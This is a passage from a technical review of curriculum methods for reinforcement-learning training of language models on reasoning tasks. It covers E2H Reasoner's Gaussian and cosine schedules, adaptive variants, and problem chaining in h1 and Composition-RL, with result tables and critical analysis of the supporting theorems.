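| Medium | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Test only | 8 | 6 | 5 |

E2H Reasoner trains on the first four levels. The last one tests whether the model can solve problems harder than any it has practised.

The other two data sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), have no such labels, so the researchers had the base model answer each training question 20 times. They called a question trivial if up to 25% of the answers were wrong, easy if up to 50% were, medium if up to 75% were, and hard above that. The hard level therefore includes both questions the model got right four times out of 20, which GRPO can readily learn from, and questions it never got right.

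The reward follows the design of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. An answer in the required format earns partial credit, and a correct answer in that format earns full credit. The format credit can produce nonzero advantages even when every answer is wrong. But once the model has learned the format, every rollout earns this credit, so rewards differ only when some answers are correct and others are not.

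### Four ways to order the levels

Sequential scheduling, the traditional form of curriculum learning, trains on one level at a time. Parashar and colleagues warn that the model may forget the easier levels once it stops training on them. It may also overfit to them by learning short answers or simple patterns that earn full reward on trivial problems but fail on hard ones. Balanced scheduling avoids forgetting by drawing from all four levels with equal probability throughout, but it uses many early rollouts on problems the model cannot yet solve. A related schedule in *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) raises only the maximum difficulty, so easier problems stay in the training data.

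E2H Reasoner has two schedules of its own. The cosine schedule starts with probabilities of 50%, 33%, 17% and 0% for the trivial, easy, medium and hard levels, and ends with the same numbers in reverse. It follows a cosine curve in between and has no settings to adjust.

The Gaussian schedule places the four levels at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and moves a point x from one end to the other. Levels near the point get a high probability. At update t out of T, with K levels,

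x = (t/T)^β × (K − 1)

weight of the level at position j = exp(−(x − j)² / (2σ²))

and dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the probabilities. The setting σ controls how widely the sampling spreads around the point. A small σ gives nearly sequential training. The setting β controls the timing: if it is below 1, the point moves quickly at first and then slows down, so the model spends less time on easy problems and more on hard ones.

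With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a quarter of the way through training, x = √0.25 × 3 = 1.5. This is halfway between easy and medium, so each has a weight of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607. Trivial and hard are each 1.5 units away and have a weight of exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. Dividing by the sum of the weights, about 1.235, gives probabilities of 49% each for easy and medium and 1% each for trivial and hard. At the end of training, 88% of the problems are hard and 12% are medium.

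The schedules differ greatly at the quarter mark:

| Schedule | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cosine | 43% | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 1% | 18% | 54% | 27% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tested these three Gaussian settings. By the halfway point, hard problems make up about 47% of the samples with β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, 17% with both at 0.5, and almost none with β = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

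### What the easy levels add and what the schedule adds

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same base model as in the star-graph experiments, and trained it with GRPO for 1,600 updates in groups of eight rollouts. Accuracy on the hard level was as follows:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard level only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
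| Four levels, balanced | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| Four levels, sequential | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Four levels, cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Four levels, best Gaussian | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

In Blocksworld, training on hard problems alone left accuracy at 0%, and including the other levels raised it to 21.1%. The Gaussian schedule added another 11.8 points. A second table in the paper lists balanced training at 26.3%, which would reduce the schedule's contribution to 6.6 points.

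The single-move problems, which made up the trivial level, were essential for learning six-move plans. When the researchers left out only that level, the model reached 55.5% on two-move plans and 15.5% on four-move plans, but still 0% on six-move plans. A single-move problem offers four possible actions, so a random choice is right a quarter of the time. The trivial level was also the only one on which the base model had any measured success, at 4%. Those measurements used one answer per problem, always taking the most likely token. The base model scored 0% on two-move plans this way, but training without the trivial level taught it many of them, so its true pass rate cannot have been zero.

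Countdown shows the opposite pattern. Adding the three easier levels left accuracy on five-number puzzles unchanged at 18.1%, and the schedule then raised it to 41.0%. But balanced training used only a quarter as many hard puzzles, so the easier ones were a good substitute for the hard ones they replaced. On MATH, where the base model already solved 17.6% of the hard problems, adding the easier levels raised accuracy by 8.1 points and the schedule raised it by another 2.4.

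The Gaussian figures are the best of three settings, chosen separately for each task. In Blocksworld, the best setting was β = 0.25 with σ = 0.75. The other two reached 10.5% and 2.0%, well below balanced training. In Countdown, the best was β = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, and the others reached 18.9% and 17.1%, about the same as balanced training. The three settings averaged 15.1% in Blocksworld, 25.7% in Countdown and 47.8% on MATH. Parashar and colleagues argue that the method does not need extensive tuning, and three trial runs are few, but the balanced baseline had only one configuration, so part of the schedule's apparent advantage comes from choosing the best of three results.

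The Gaussian schedule also changes how many problems of each level the model trains on. With both settings at 0.5, a run of 12,800 samples contained 1,628 trivial, 2,997 easy, 4,595 medium and 3,580 hard problems, compared with 3,200 of each under balanced training. Some of the Countdown gain could therefore come from the extra medium puzzles rather than from the order of the problems. Training on the same 12,800 problems in shuffled order would show how much the order matters, but the published comparisons do not include such a run.

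The gains extended to problems harder than any in training. On six-number Countdown puzzles, accuracy was 9.2% after balanced training and 19.2% with the Gaussian schedule, compared with 5.3% after training directly on six-number puzzles. On level 5 of MATH, the Gaussian schedule reached 27.6% without training on any level 5 problems, while direct training lowered accuracy from the base model's 8.2% to 3.7%. If direct training had only lacked signal, the zero advantages would have left the model almost unchanged, so the updates must have done some harm.

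Fine-tuning on worked solutions is an alternative when they are available. In Blocksworld it gave 55.3% on the hard level, much better than any schedule, but in Countdown it gave only 4.6%, and 0% on six-number puzzles.

### Forgetting, overfitting and the collapse of the cosine schedule

Sequential training caused forgetting. In Blocksworld, Qwen 1.5B ended with 46% accuracy on single-move problems, compared with 98% after balanced training. In Countdown, its accuracy on two-number puzzles was 57.7% instead of 96.1%. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found the same tendency in separate logical reasoning tasks, where drawing 20% of each batch from earlier stages helped mostly on the easier levels. Neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order matched a uniform mixture overall in those tests, although easy-to-hard favoured the hard problems.

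The cosine schedule failed differently. In Blocksworld, the model trained with it scored 100% on the trivial and easy levels, 15.5% on medium and 0% on hard. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that the model trained on easy problems for too long and did not adapt when training moved to hard ones.

This comparison isolates the effect of order, because the cosine schedule and balanced training use the same number of problems from each level. Accuracy on the hard level fell from at least 21.1% with balanced training to zero with the cosine schedule. On MATH, the cosine schedule raised it by 1.3 points. The researchers conclude that the cosine schedule suits tasks on which the base model already does reasonably well at every level, and that moving away from easy problems faster works better when hard problems almost never earn a reward.

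The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, may also have contributed. In these runs it fell along a cosine curve, averaging about 18% of its peak in the second half, when the cosine schedule introduces most of the hard problems. If each problem counts in proportion to the learning rate at the time, hard problems make up 12.5% of the training under the cosine schedule, compared with 25% under balanced training. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether overfitting or small late updates hurt performance more.

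### Choosing problems by how often the model solves them

A fixed schedule does not adjust to what the model has learned. Self-Evolve, the method in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the choice of problems during training. In the version that Parashar and colleagues used for comparison, it favours problems that the model solves about half the time and moves on once the solve rate rises above that. If a reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A group of answers is also most likely to include both right and wrong ones at that pass rate. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) cites a proof by Sanghwan Bae and colleagues that the expected improvement from an update is greatest at intermediate difficulty.

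With Qwen 1.5B, Self-Evolve reached 13.8% on the hard level of Blocksworld, 17.8% on Countdown and 48.6% on MATH. It matched the best Gaussian schedule on MATH but did no better than balanced training on the two puzzles. Parashar and colleagues argue that solving a problem half the time is not enough preparation for the next level. If errors are independent, a model that gets single moves right half the time completes a six-move plan 1.6% of the time, while one that gets them right 95% of the time completes it 74% of the time. The problems a model learns most from at a given moment may therefore not be the ones that best prepare it for the target.

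DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, instead discards every group in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and draws new problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. Every remaining group provides a training signal, but filling the batch takes many rollouts when successes are rare. A schedule that selects suitable levels of difficulty reduces this waste, and Parashar and colleagues found that combining E2H with DAPO lowered the share of batches with no signal.

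Combining the schedules with DAPO also helps to explain the cosine schedule's collapse. On four-move Blocksworld problems, the cosine schedule's accuracy was 15.5% with GRPO and 96.4% with DAPO, compared with 89.3% for DAPO alone. Under GRPO, problems that the model always solves take up space in the batch, while DAPO replaces them with problems it can still learn from. This suggests that much of the apparent overfitting was wasted training. The Gaussian schedule's accuracy on six-number Countdown puzzles also rose, from 19.2% with GRPO to 30.1% with DAPO.

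Pant and colleagues made the Gaussian schedule adaptive. Every 100 updates, their program tests the model on 100 held-out problems from each level. The program lowers β to move on faster if accuracy is higher than expected for that stage, and raises β if accuracy is lower. If accuracy on the two easiest levels has fallen from its earlier best, the program raises σ to bring more easy problems back into the mixture.

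They compared this with the fixed Gaussian schedule and plain GRPO on Countdown puzzles with two to five numbers. The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 3 billion weights. They trained four times with each method, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy over the four levels was:

| Method | Four runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7%, 7.7% | 26.4% |
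| Fixed Gaussian | 44.5%, 41.9%, 19.2%, 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Adaptive Gaussian | 45.8%, 58.9%, 25.1%, 39.9% | 42.4% |

On the two seeds where plain GRPO worked, it did about as well as the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule's higher mean comes from the other two seeds, where plain GRPO collapsed and the schedule did not. Avoiding collapse is useful, but the spread between runs is larger than the differences between the means. On five-number puzzles, the adaptive schedule scored 11.5% and the fixed one 9.7%, a difference of about five of 250 problems. Parashar and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds. If their runs varied as much as these, a difference of several points between two schedules could easily be chance.

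### Cases where the schedule did not help

The clearest counterexample comes from the same paper. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a larger model in the same series, solved 1.0% of the six-move Blocksworld problems before training. After training on the hard level alone, it solved 72.4%, compared with about 38% after balanced training and 53.3% with the best Gaussian schedule. It also solved 48.3% of the eight-move problems, more than twice as many as with the schedule. It did much worse on single-move and two-move problems, solving 50.0% and 42.2% of them respectively.

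This fits a pass rate of 1%, at which about 8% of groups of eight answers contain both correct and incorrect ones. Training can then start without easier problems, and each easy problem included takes the place of a hard one. However, the Llama model also started at 1.0% accuracy, and training on hard problems alone left it at 0%, while the best Gaussian schedule raised it to 44.1%. Initial accuracy on a single answer per problem is evidently too crude to predict whether a model needs the easier levels.

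On Countdown's five-number puzzles, which it had practised, the Llama model scored about the same with balanced training (47.9%) as with the Gaussian schedule (46.5%). On six-number puzzles, which neither run had trained on, it scored 2.7% with balanced training and 24.3% with the Gaussian schedule. On MATH, the cosine schedule worked best for this model, scoring 34.3% on the hard level compared with 22.0% for balanced training.

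The results on GSM8K and AQuA, where error rates defined the levels, are less informative. The Gaussian schedule raised Qwen 1.5B's accuracy from 49.9% to 51.8% on the hard part of GSM8K and from 21.0% to 34.2% on the hard part of AQuA. Sequential training did slightly better on the hard part of GSM8K, at 52.2%. The percentages for hard AQuA questions are all close to multiples of 1/38, which suggests that the test had 38 such questions and that the gain was five more correct answers.

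In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found more reason to doubt the value of ordering. They trained six models with 0.6 billion to 9 billion weights on generated word problems and on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They compared a random order with two easy-to-hard and two hard-to-easy schedules, and tested the models on problems longer than those in training. No schedule was consistently better than random order. For instance, a Llama model with 1 billion weights solved 3% of the word problems with 11 or more steps before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard.

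The randomly ordered runs in these tests used the same easy problems as the scheduled ones, and the base models solved many of them from the start. The small Llama model, for example, was right on 95% of single-step word problems. The model therefore had successes to learn from in every run, and an unordered mixture can act as a curriculum without a schedule, as it did on the star graphs. This agrees with Vastola and colleagues' finding that curricula matter mainly when rewards are rare. Mordig and colleagues did not test a Gaussian schedule or one that adapts to the model, and they note that a curriculum could still speed up learning without changing the final accuracy.

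Later work has moved towards fitting the range of difficulty to each model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a rule that picks the hardest range in which the model can still earn a reward on enough problems, and adjusts the range after each round of training. Under this rule, one model with 7 billion weights started with only the hardest group and added easier ones in the second and third rounds, the reverse of the usual order.

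### Problems the base model failed in 256 attempts

Parashar and colleagues report that E2H Reasoner enabled models to solve problems that the base model had failed to solve in up to 256 attempts. They dispute the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, which rests partly on evidence that base models often match or overtake trained models when both get many attempts per problem.

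After 256 failures, however, the base model's pass rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also excluded unlikely tokens when sampling, keeping at most the 50 most likely at each step and only as many as were needed to cover 90% of the probability. These rules could have made a solution that depends on an unusual step impossible to sample, even if the base model gave it some probability.

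They also tested the models they had trained on MATH on two collections of competition problems. With 32 attempts per problem, Qwen 1.5B solved five of the 30 problems (16.7%) in AIME 2024, an American contest, after training with either E2H schedule, and three (10.0%) after plain GRPO. On OlympiadBench, a larger collection, the cosine schedule gave 40.0% and plain GRPO 33.3%. For the Llama model, the cosine schedule gave 30.0% on OlympiadBench, Self-Evolve 29.3% and plain GRPO 22.0%. These results show that the benefit persists with more attempts. But they only compare training methods, so they do not show what the base model could have solved.

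### What the theorems prove and what they assume

Parashar and colleagues support the method with two theorems about training in stages, where stage K is the target task. The theorems concern approximate policy iteration, a procedure that alternates between estimating how much reward each possible action will bring and changing the policy to favour the best ones. The first theorem limits how far the final policy can fall short of the best possible one:

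shortfall ≤ sum over stages 1 to K of (remaining starting error + estimation error + update error) + sum over stages 1 to K − 1 of ‖Q*_K − Q*_k‖

Q*_k is the reward each action would bring under the best policy for stage k, so the last sum measures how much the right behaviour on each easier task differs from the right behaviour on the target.

None of these terms can be negative. With a single stage, the last sum is empty, and each further stage adds its own errors and a penalty for differing from the target. Adding stages can therefore only weaken the guarantee if the errors at each stage stay the same. The theorem shows that staged training has a limited shortfall if the stages resemble the target closely enough, but not that it works better than direct training. Any advantage has to come from needing fewer samples.

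The second theorem estimates those samples. Apart from logarithms and shared constants, the cost of stage k is proportional to L_k²/ε_k², where ε_k is the error allowed at that stage and L_k is a quantity that the researchers take to be smaller for easier stages. They assume that each step back from the target multiplies the allowed error by a factor e (an ordinary variable here, unrelated to the constant 2.718) and divides L by a factor l. Each earlier stage then costs (e × l)² times less than the next, and

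cost of all earlier stages ÷ cost of the final stage ≤ 1/(e × l)² + 1/(e × l)⁴ + … + 1/(e × l)^(2(K − 1))

They also assume that training directly on the target takes m times as much training as the final stage of the curriculum, with m greater than 1. Staged training then takes less training overall if the sum above is less than m − 1.

The paper's example has K = 3, e × l = 1.4 and m = 1.8. The earlier stages take at most 1/1.96 + 1/3.84 ≈ 0.51 + 0.26 = 0.77 times as much training as the final one, which is within the allowance of 0.8. On these figures, the whole curriculum takes 1.77 units of training and direct training takes 1.8, a saving of less than 2%. With four stages, as in the experiments, the sum rises to 0.90 and exceeds the allowance. Four stages could still need less training than the direct approach, because the sum is only an upper limit. For the same reason, the condition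 is sufficient but not necessary, although the paper presents it as both.

The crucial assumption is that earlier stages reduce the training needed in the last one, by an amount expressed as m. This is the benefit that the theory is supposed to establish. When rewards are extremely sparse, m could be enormous, because easier tasks can make successes on the target thousands of times more frequent. But when a model can already learn from the hard problems, as the 3-billion-weight Qwen model could in Blocksworld, m may be close to 1, and the extra stages may add more training than they save. The theorem gives no way to calculate m for a particular model and task.

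The comparison is also uneven because the sample count for staged training corresponds to a shortfall of ε plus penalties for the differences between stages, while direct training has no such penalties. Both counts are upper limits, so comparing them does not show which method needs fewer samples. The theory also describes strictly sequential stages and a learner that estimates the value of each action with a linear formula. GRPO makes no such estimates, and the most successful schedules in the experiments mixed several levels at once.

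As evidence, Parashar and colleagues compare two Blocksworld runs. The Gaussian run used 3,580 hard problems, while training on the hard level alone used 12,800 and learned nothing. Both runs used 12,800 problems in total, so the curriculum needed fewer hard problems but no less training. Balanced training used even fewer hard problems, 3,200, and was twice as accurate on the hard level as the Gaussian run, which reached 10.5% with β and σ at 0.5. These results show that easy problems can replace hard ones that the model never solves, but not that the schedule saves samples.

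## Joining short problems into longer and longer chains: h1

E2H Reasoner needs a training set that already contains hard problems. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) instead make hard problems by joining easy ones into a chain, so that each answer becomes a number in the next question. They trained a small model on single problems, then on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. This nearly tripled its accuracy on chains of four and five and improved its results on contest mathematics that was not in its training. They also give a mathematical argument for why training directly on long chains fails, although their experiments only partly fit it.

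### How to build a chain

The building blocks are atomic tasks, meaning short problems with a checkable answer that the base model usually solves. Most of the experiments use GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that also appear in the E2H tests. An adapter links two problems by turning the answer to one into a number in the next. It can pass the answer on unchanged, add to it, multiply it or convert its units. A chain of three might look like this:

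1. Mia packs six boxes of four candles each, and two candles break. How many are intact?
2. A shop buys three more candles than the answer to question 1, at $2 each, and pays with $60. How much change does it get?
3. A train carries ten times as many passengers as the answer to question 2, and a quarter of them get off. How many remain?

Mia has 22 intact candles. The shop buys 25 for $50 and gets $10 back, so the train carries 100 passengers and 75 remain. The model is given all three questions at once and gets a reward of 1 for a final answer of 75 and 0 for anything else. If it does not subtract the broken candles, its final answer is 45. If it solves every problem but misses the words "three more", its final answer is 120.

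Chains that put new numbers into the problems change the correct answers, which then have to be recomputed. For problems from the MATH collection, Motwani and colleagues instead rewrote a number in terms of the previous answer but kept its value the same, so the known answer to the last problem stayed correct.

h1 trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO, the same algorithm used for the star graphs. Each length got 200 updates, each with 16 rollouts of one chain, and the whole curriculum took only about 16,000 rollouts. The checkpoint with the best validation score at each length became the starting point for the next.

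### Why accuracy on single problems is not enough

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems, but only 35.1% of pairs and 20.1% of three-problem chains. If errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828² = 68.5% of pairs and 56.7% of three-problem chains. More training on single problems raised accuracy on them to 86.8%, but accuracy on pairs only to 37.1%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising single operations gives only marginal gains on chains of them.

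Motwani and colleagues account for the gap with a second factor, which they call horizon-dependent reliability. Let p be the accuracy on single problems and s_j the probability that everything is still correct after step j. Then

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

where σ_j measures how well the model copes with the additional demands of step j in a chain. For pairs, σ₂ is 0.351/0.685 ≈ 0.51, so chaining alone costs the model about half of the successes it should have had.

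They suggest that σ reflects skills such as keeping track of intermediate values. In one sample answer, the untrained model correctly calculated a cost of $20. The next problem should have used that number as 20 gallons of root beer, but the model started with 5. However, σ also depends on anything else that makes chained problems harder, such as an unfamiliar format or awkward numbers. Giving the model each rewritten problem alone, with the correct number already filled in, would help separate these causes.

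Large models show the gap too. *R-HORIZON* (2025), which chains problems in a similar way, tested DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AIME 2025 contest. The model solved 87.3% of single problems but only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. In an analysis of the errors, few came from the links between problems. Most were mistakes within a single problem, and models also often stopped before reaching the last one.

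### How the required batch grows with the length of the chain

If each of H steps succeeds with probability q when all earlier steps are correct, the whole chain succeeds with probability q^H. For q = 0.5, that is 1 in 32 for five steps, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in a million for twenty.

An update averages over a batch of N rollouts. If the success rate s is small, nearly all the useful information comes from the successes, and there are N × s of them on average. Their number varies from batch to batch with a variance of about N × s. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the average signal divided by its variance, is therefore roughly

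SNR ≈ (N × s)² / (N × s) = N × s

Motwani and colleagues derive the same scaling for the policy-gradient update itself. They also show that, with a suitable step size, the expected improvement from an update is at least

improvement without noise × SNR / (1 + SNR)

Guaranteeing half of the noise-free improvement requires an SNR of 1, which takes a batch of about 1/s rollouts. When training directly on the full chain, s = q^H, so the batch must grow as (1/q)^H. At q = 0.5, this means about 1,000 rollouts per update for ten steps and about a million for twenty. The average update also shrinks, because improving one step helps only when all the others are right. A larger learning rate could compensate for the smaller updates, but not for the noise.

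Now suppose that training proceeds one length at a time and that the goal is to solve the full chain with probability c. The model moves on from stage k once it gets step k right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small enough that (1 − ε)^H = c. This gives

ε ≈ −ln(c) / H

For c = 0.5, ε is about 0.69/H. When stage k begins, the model already gets the earlier steps right with probability at least c, so the success rate starts at c × q or more, which is at least 0.25 in this example. Successes are never rare. Towards the end of the stage, failures at step k become rare instead, and the update needs some of these to learn from. A batch contains about N × ε of them, so the SNR is about N × ε and the required batch is

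N ≈ 1/ε ≈ H / 0.69

Ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 rollouts for ten steps and 29 for twenty. Doubling the chain length doubles the batch size, whereas under direct training it squares the batch size. There are H stages, so total training also grows polynomially with H. In the same analysis, rewarding every correct intermediate step gives the same scaling as the curriculum.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In a simplified version of their setting, the base model picks at random from a fixed number of options at each step. With ten options and five steps, it finds the correct sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. If it learns one step at a time, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 50 in total. This advantage requires each stage to be only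 moderately harder than the last. A stage that added three new steps at once would take about 1,000 attempts to succeed once.

### What the argument assumes

In Motwani and colleagues' proof, one block of the model's weights determines accuracy on single problems, and each later step has a separate block that determines its reliability, σ. Training on short chains therefore cannot improve σ for steps beyond the end of those chains. A real network uses the same weights for every step, so training on pairs of problems may help or hurt performance on the fifth problem in a chain.

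Every step must also start with a success rate that is neither close to zero nor close to one. If the model could never solve one of the atomic tasks, the stage that introduced it would provide too little reward to learn from, just as direct training does.

The proof also assumes that the model masters each stage before moving on and does not forget it. The paper argues that forgetting is unlikely because every longer chain contains the shorter ones. But in the experiment, training moved on after a fixed 200 updates, whether or not the model had mastered the stage. To solve half of the five-problem chains, the model would need about 87% reliability at every step, and it never came close to that on the later steps.

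Finally, the effect of the weights on a step's success rate must not shrink too quickly as that rate approaches 1 − ε. If it shrank exponentially, training could still need an enormous number of updates, even with small batches. *h1* states in its 2025 abstract that a curriculum "achieves" an exponential improvement, but uses the more cautious "could achieve" in its abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

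### Results on chains of up to five problems

The alternatives in this table used about as much computation as the full curriculum:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All five lengths, uniform mixture | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
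| Curriculum up to 3 | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| Curriculum up to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum was the only approach that improved accuracy on the longer chains. The percentages for five-problem chains are consistent with a test set of 336 chains, which would mean that the number solved rose from 12 to 33. Most of that gain appeared by the end of training on chains of up to three problems. The last two stages added about four solved chains, which could be due to chance.

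Dividing the accuracy at each chain length by the accuracy at the previous length roughly measures how reliably the model solves the added problem. This ratio rose from 42% to 68% for the second problem, from 57% to 62% for the third, and from 33% to 52% for the fourth. It stayed at about 52% for the fifth, even though the final stage trained on chains of five. The gain on those chains therefore came from solving the earlier problems more often.

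Training only on chains of five failed, but chains of this length are too short to test a claim about exponential growth, because the signal was not vanishingly small. If every such chain had the average success rate of 3.6%, about 44% of groups of 16 would have contained both successes and failures. The formula then gives an SNR of about 0.57, enough for roughly a third of the noise-free improvement. The run did raise accuracy on pairs by eight points.

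The failure of the uniform mixture fits the theory even less well. Motwani and colleagues calculate that a mixture should take only about H times as long as the curriculum, because one update in H falls at the length where the model can currently learn the most. But accuracy on pairs fell from 35.1% to 12.7%, so the updates must have done some harm, as in direct training on the hardest MATH problems. The published figures do not show what went wrong or whether it would happen again.

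The curriculum also worked on two other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on chains of up to three, went from 11.8% to 35.3% on pairs and from 1.3% to 6.7% on chains of four. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the MATH chains, improved from 26.0% to 31.4% on chains of four. That model reached 29.0% after training on single problems alone, so the benefit of chaining was much smaller.

Long problems are often scarce outside synthetic data, so Motwani and colleagues also tried a curriculum with fewer long chains. With 100 chains of each length from one to four, accuracy on the longest was 16.6%. With 175 chains of length one, 100 of length two, 75 of length three and 50 of length four, it was 16.1%, but training used 24% more tokens.

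### Chains longer than any in training

The trained model also improved on chains of six, seven and eight problems, which it had never practised. Accuracy rose from 0% to 3.5% on chains of six and from 0% to 2.2% on chains of eight. With up to 128 attempts per chain, it still clearly outperformed both the base model and a model trained on single problems. The latter soon fell back to the base model's level as the number of attempts grew. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the curriculum taught the model new abilities instead of only sharpening existing ones.

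But moderate gains in reliability can also produce a large lead at 128 attempts. Suppose a model already completes each step of an eight-step problem 50% of the time, and training raises that to 65%. Its chance of completing all eight steps rises from 0.4% to 3.2%, and its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from 39% to 98%. The curriculum made some long chains far easier for the model to solve, but the results don't establish whether the model learned a new skill or became more reliable at an old one.

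### Transfer to other tasks

Motwani and colleagues also tested the model on problems that they had not built from chains:

| Test | Base model | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (high-school mathematics) | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (harder word problems) | 43.1% | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
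| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Finding the largest island on a map | 15.0% | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| Putting sentences in order | 9.6% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The AIME 2024 figures are averages over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so the doubling means that the model solved an average of about three problems per pass through the contest, up from one and a half. The gain is notable because all the training material was grade-school arithmetic. Accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry and from 76.2% to 74.9% on the Game of Life, in which the model applies fixed rules to a grid of cells.

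Motwani and colleagues attribute the transfer to better tracking of intermediate results. Hash-hop, where the model follows links between random strings in a long text, supports this explanation. Training on chained problems raised accuracy from 16.0% to 18.7%, while training on single problems lowered it to 14.8%. The largest gain, in propositional logic, is harder to interpret because training on single problems almost halved the score. A score that changes this much may partly reflect the format or style of the answers.

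### Composition-RL: chaining problems that have become too easy

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) chains problems for a different reason, which is that many training problems become too easy for the model. When a 4-billion-weight model was trained on about 12,000 MATH problems, the share it solved in every attempt rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 updates, and later to about 75%. Such problems produce zero advantages, just like those the model never solves.

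Chaining makes these problems useful again. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one failure only 34% of the time. Chaining two such problems raises this to 56% if their errors are independent, and the added difficulty of solving problems in a chain raises it further.

To join two problems, a language model labels the first problem's answer X and replaces a number in the second problem with Y. It then adds a sentence relating Y to X, such as "Y is 6 less than X". This sentence gives Y the value of the number it replaced, so the known answer to the second problem remains correct. The same model checks each step and discards faulty pairs. Combining each of the 12,000 problems with 20 possible first problems produced about 199,000 usable pairs.

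Xu and colleagues then trained four base models from the Qwen3 series with GRPO. Average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics was:

| Base model | Original problems | 12,000 pairs | 199,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 16.6% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The pairs helped every model, even when there were no more pairs than original problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but most of their evidence comes from the 30-billion-weight model, which scored lower after ordinary training than the 4-billion-weight model. The larger model uses only some of its weights for each token, which may make it more sensitive to the training set-up. Its large gain may therefore come more from a low baseline than from its size.

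The researchers also tried a curriculum with the smallest model, moving from single problems to pairs and then to chains of three whenever progress levelled off. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3% to 33.0% and then to 37.9%. Going straight to the full set of pairs gave 30.5%. With equal amounts of data, chains of three alone averaged 29.8% over all six benchmarks, slightly below the 30.3% for pairs. The curriculum also involved more training in total, so its advantage may not come only from the order of the problems.

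Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why chaining helps. One is that the model learns to combine skills. After training on pairs, the 4-billion-weight model solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. The other, which they call implicit process supervision, is that rewarding a correct final answer almost always rewards a correct intermediate answer too. Only 0.43% of the rollouts they analysed reached the correct final answer with a wrong value for X.

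Control experiments suggest that the link matters. Placing two problems side by side without a link gave an average of 24.8%, below the 28.1% from the original problems. Linking them but giving the model the value of X produced 28.0%, no better than ordinary training. The benefit appeared only when the model had to find X and then use it.

They also examined 40 pairs that the model failed even though it could solve both problems separately. It went wrong at the link in 22, on the first problem in 7 and on the second in 11. This fits Motwani and colleagues' account better than the *R-HORIZON* analysis does, though the sample is small and the studies classified errors differently. After training on pairs, the model made link errors in only 7 of the 40. The original model had failed all 40, so any retrained model would probably do somewhat better on them.

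### Whether the lengths must come in order

*R-HORIZON* also reports successful training runs without stages. The base model was a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Before training, it solved 11.8% of eight-problem MATH chains. Training on single problems lowered this to 8.4%, but training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%, and training on a mix of lengths from one to four raised it to 47.8%.

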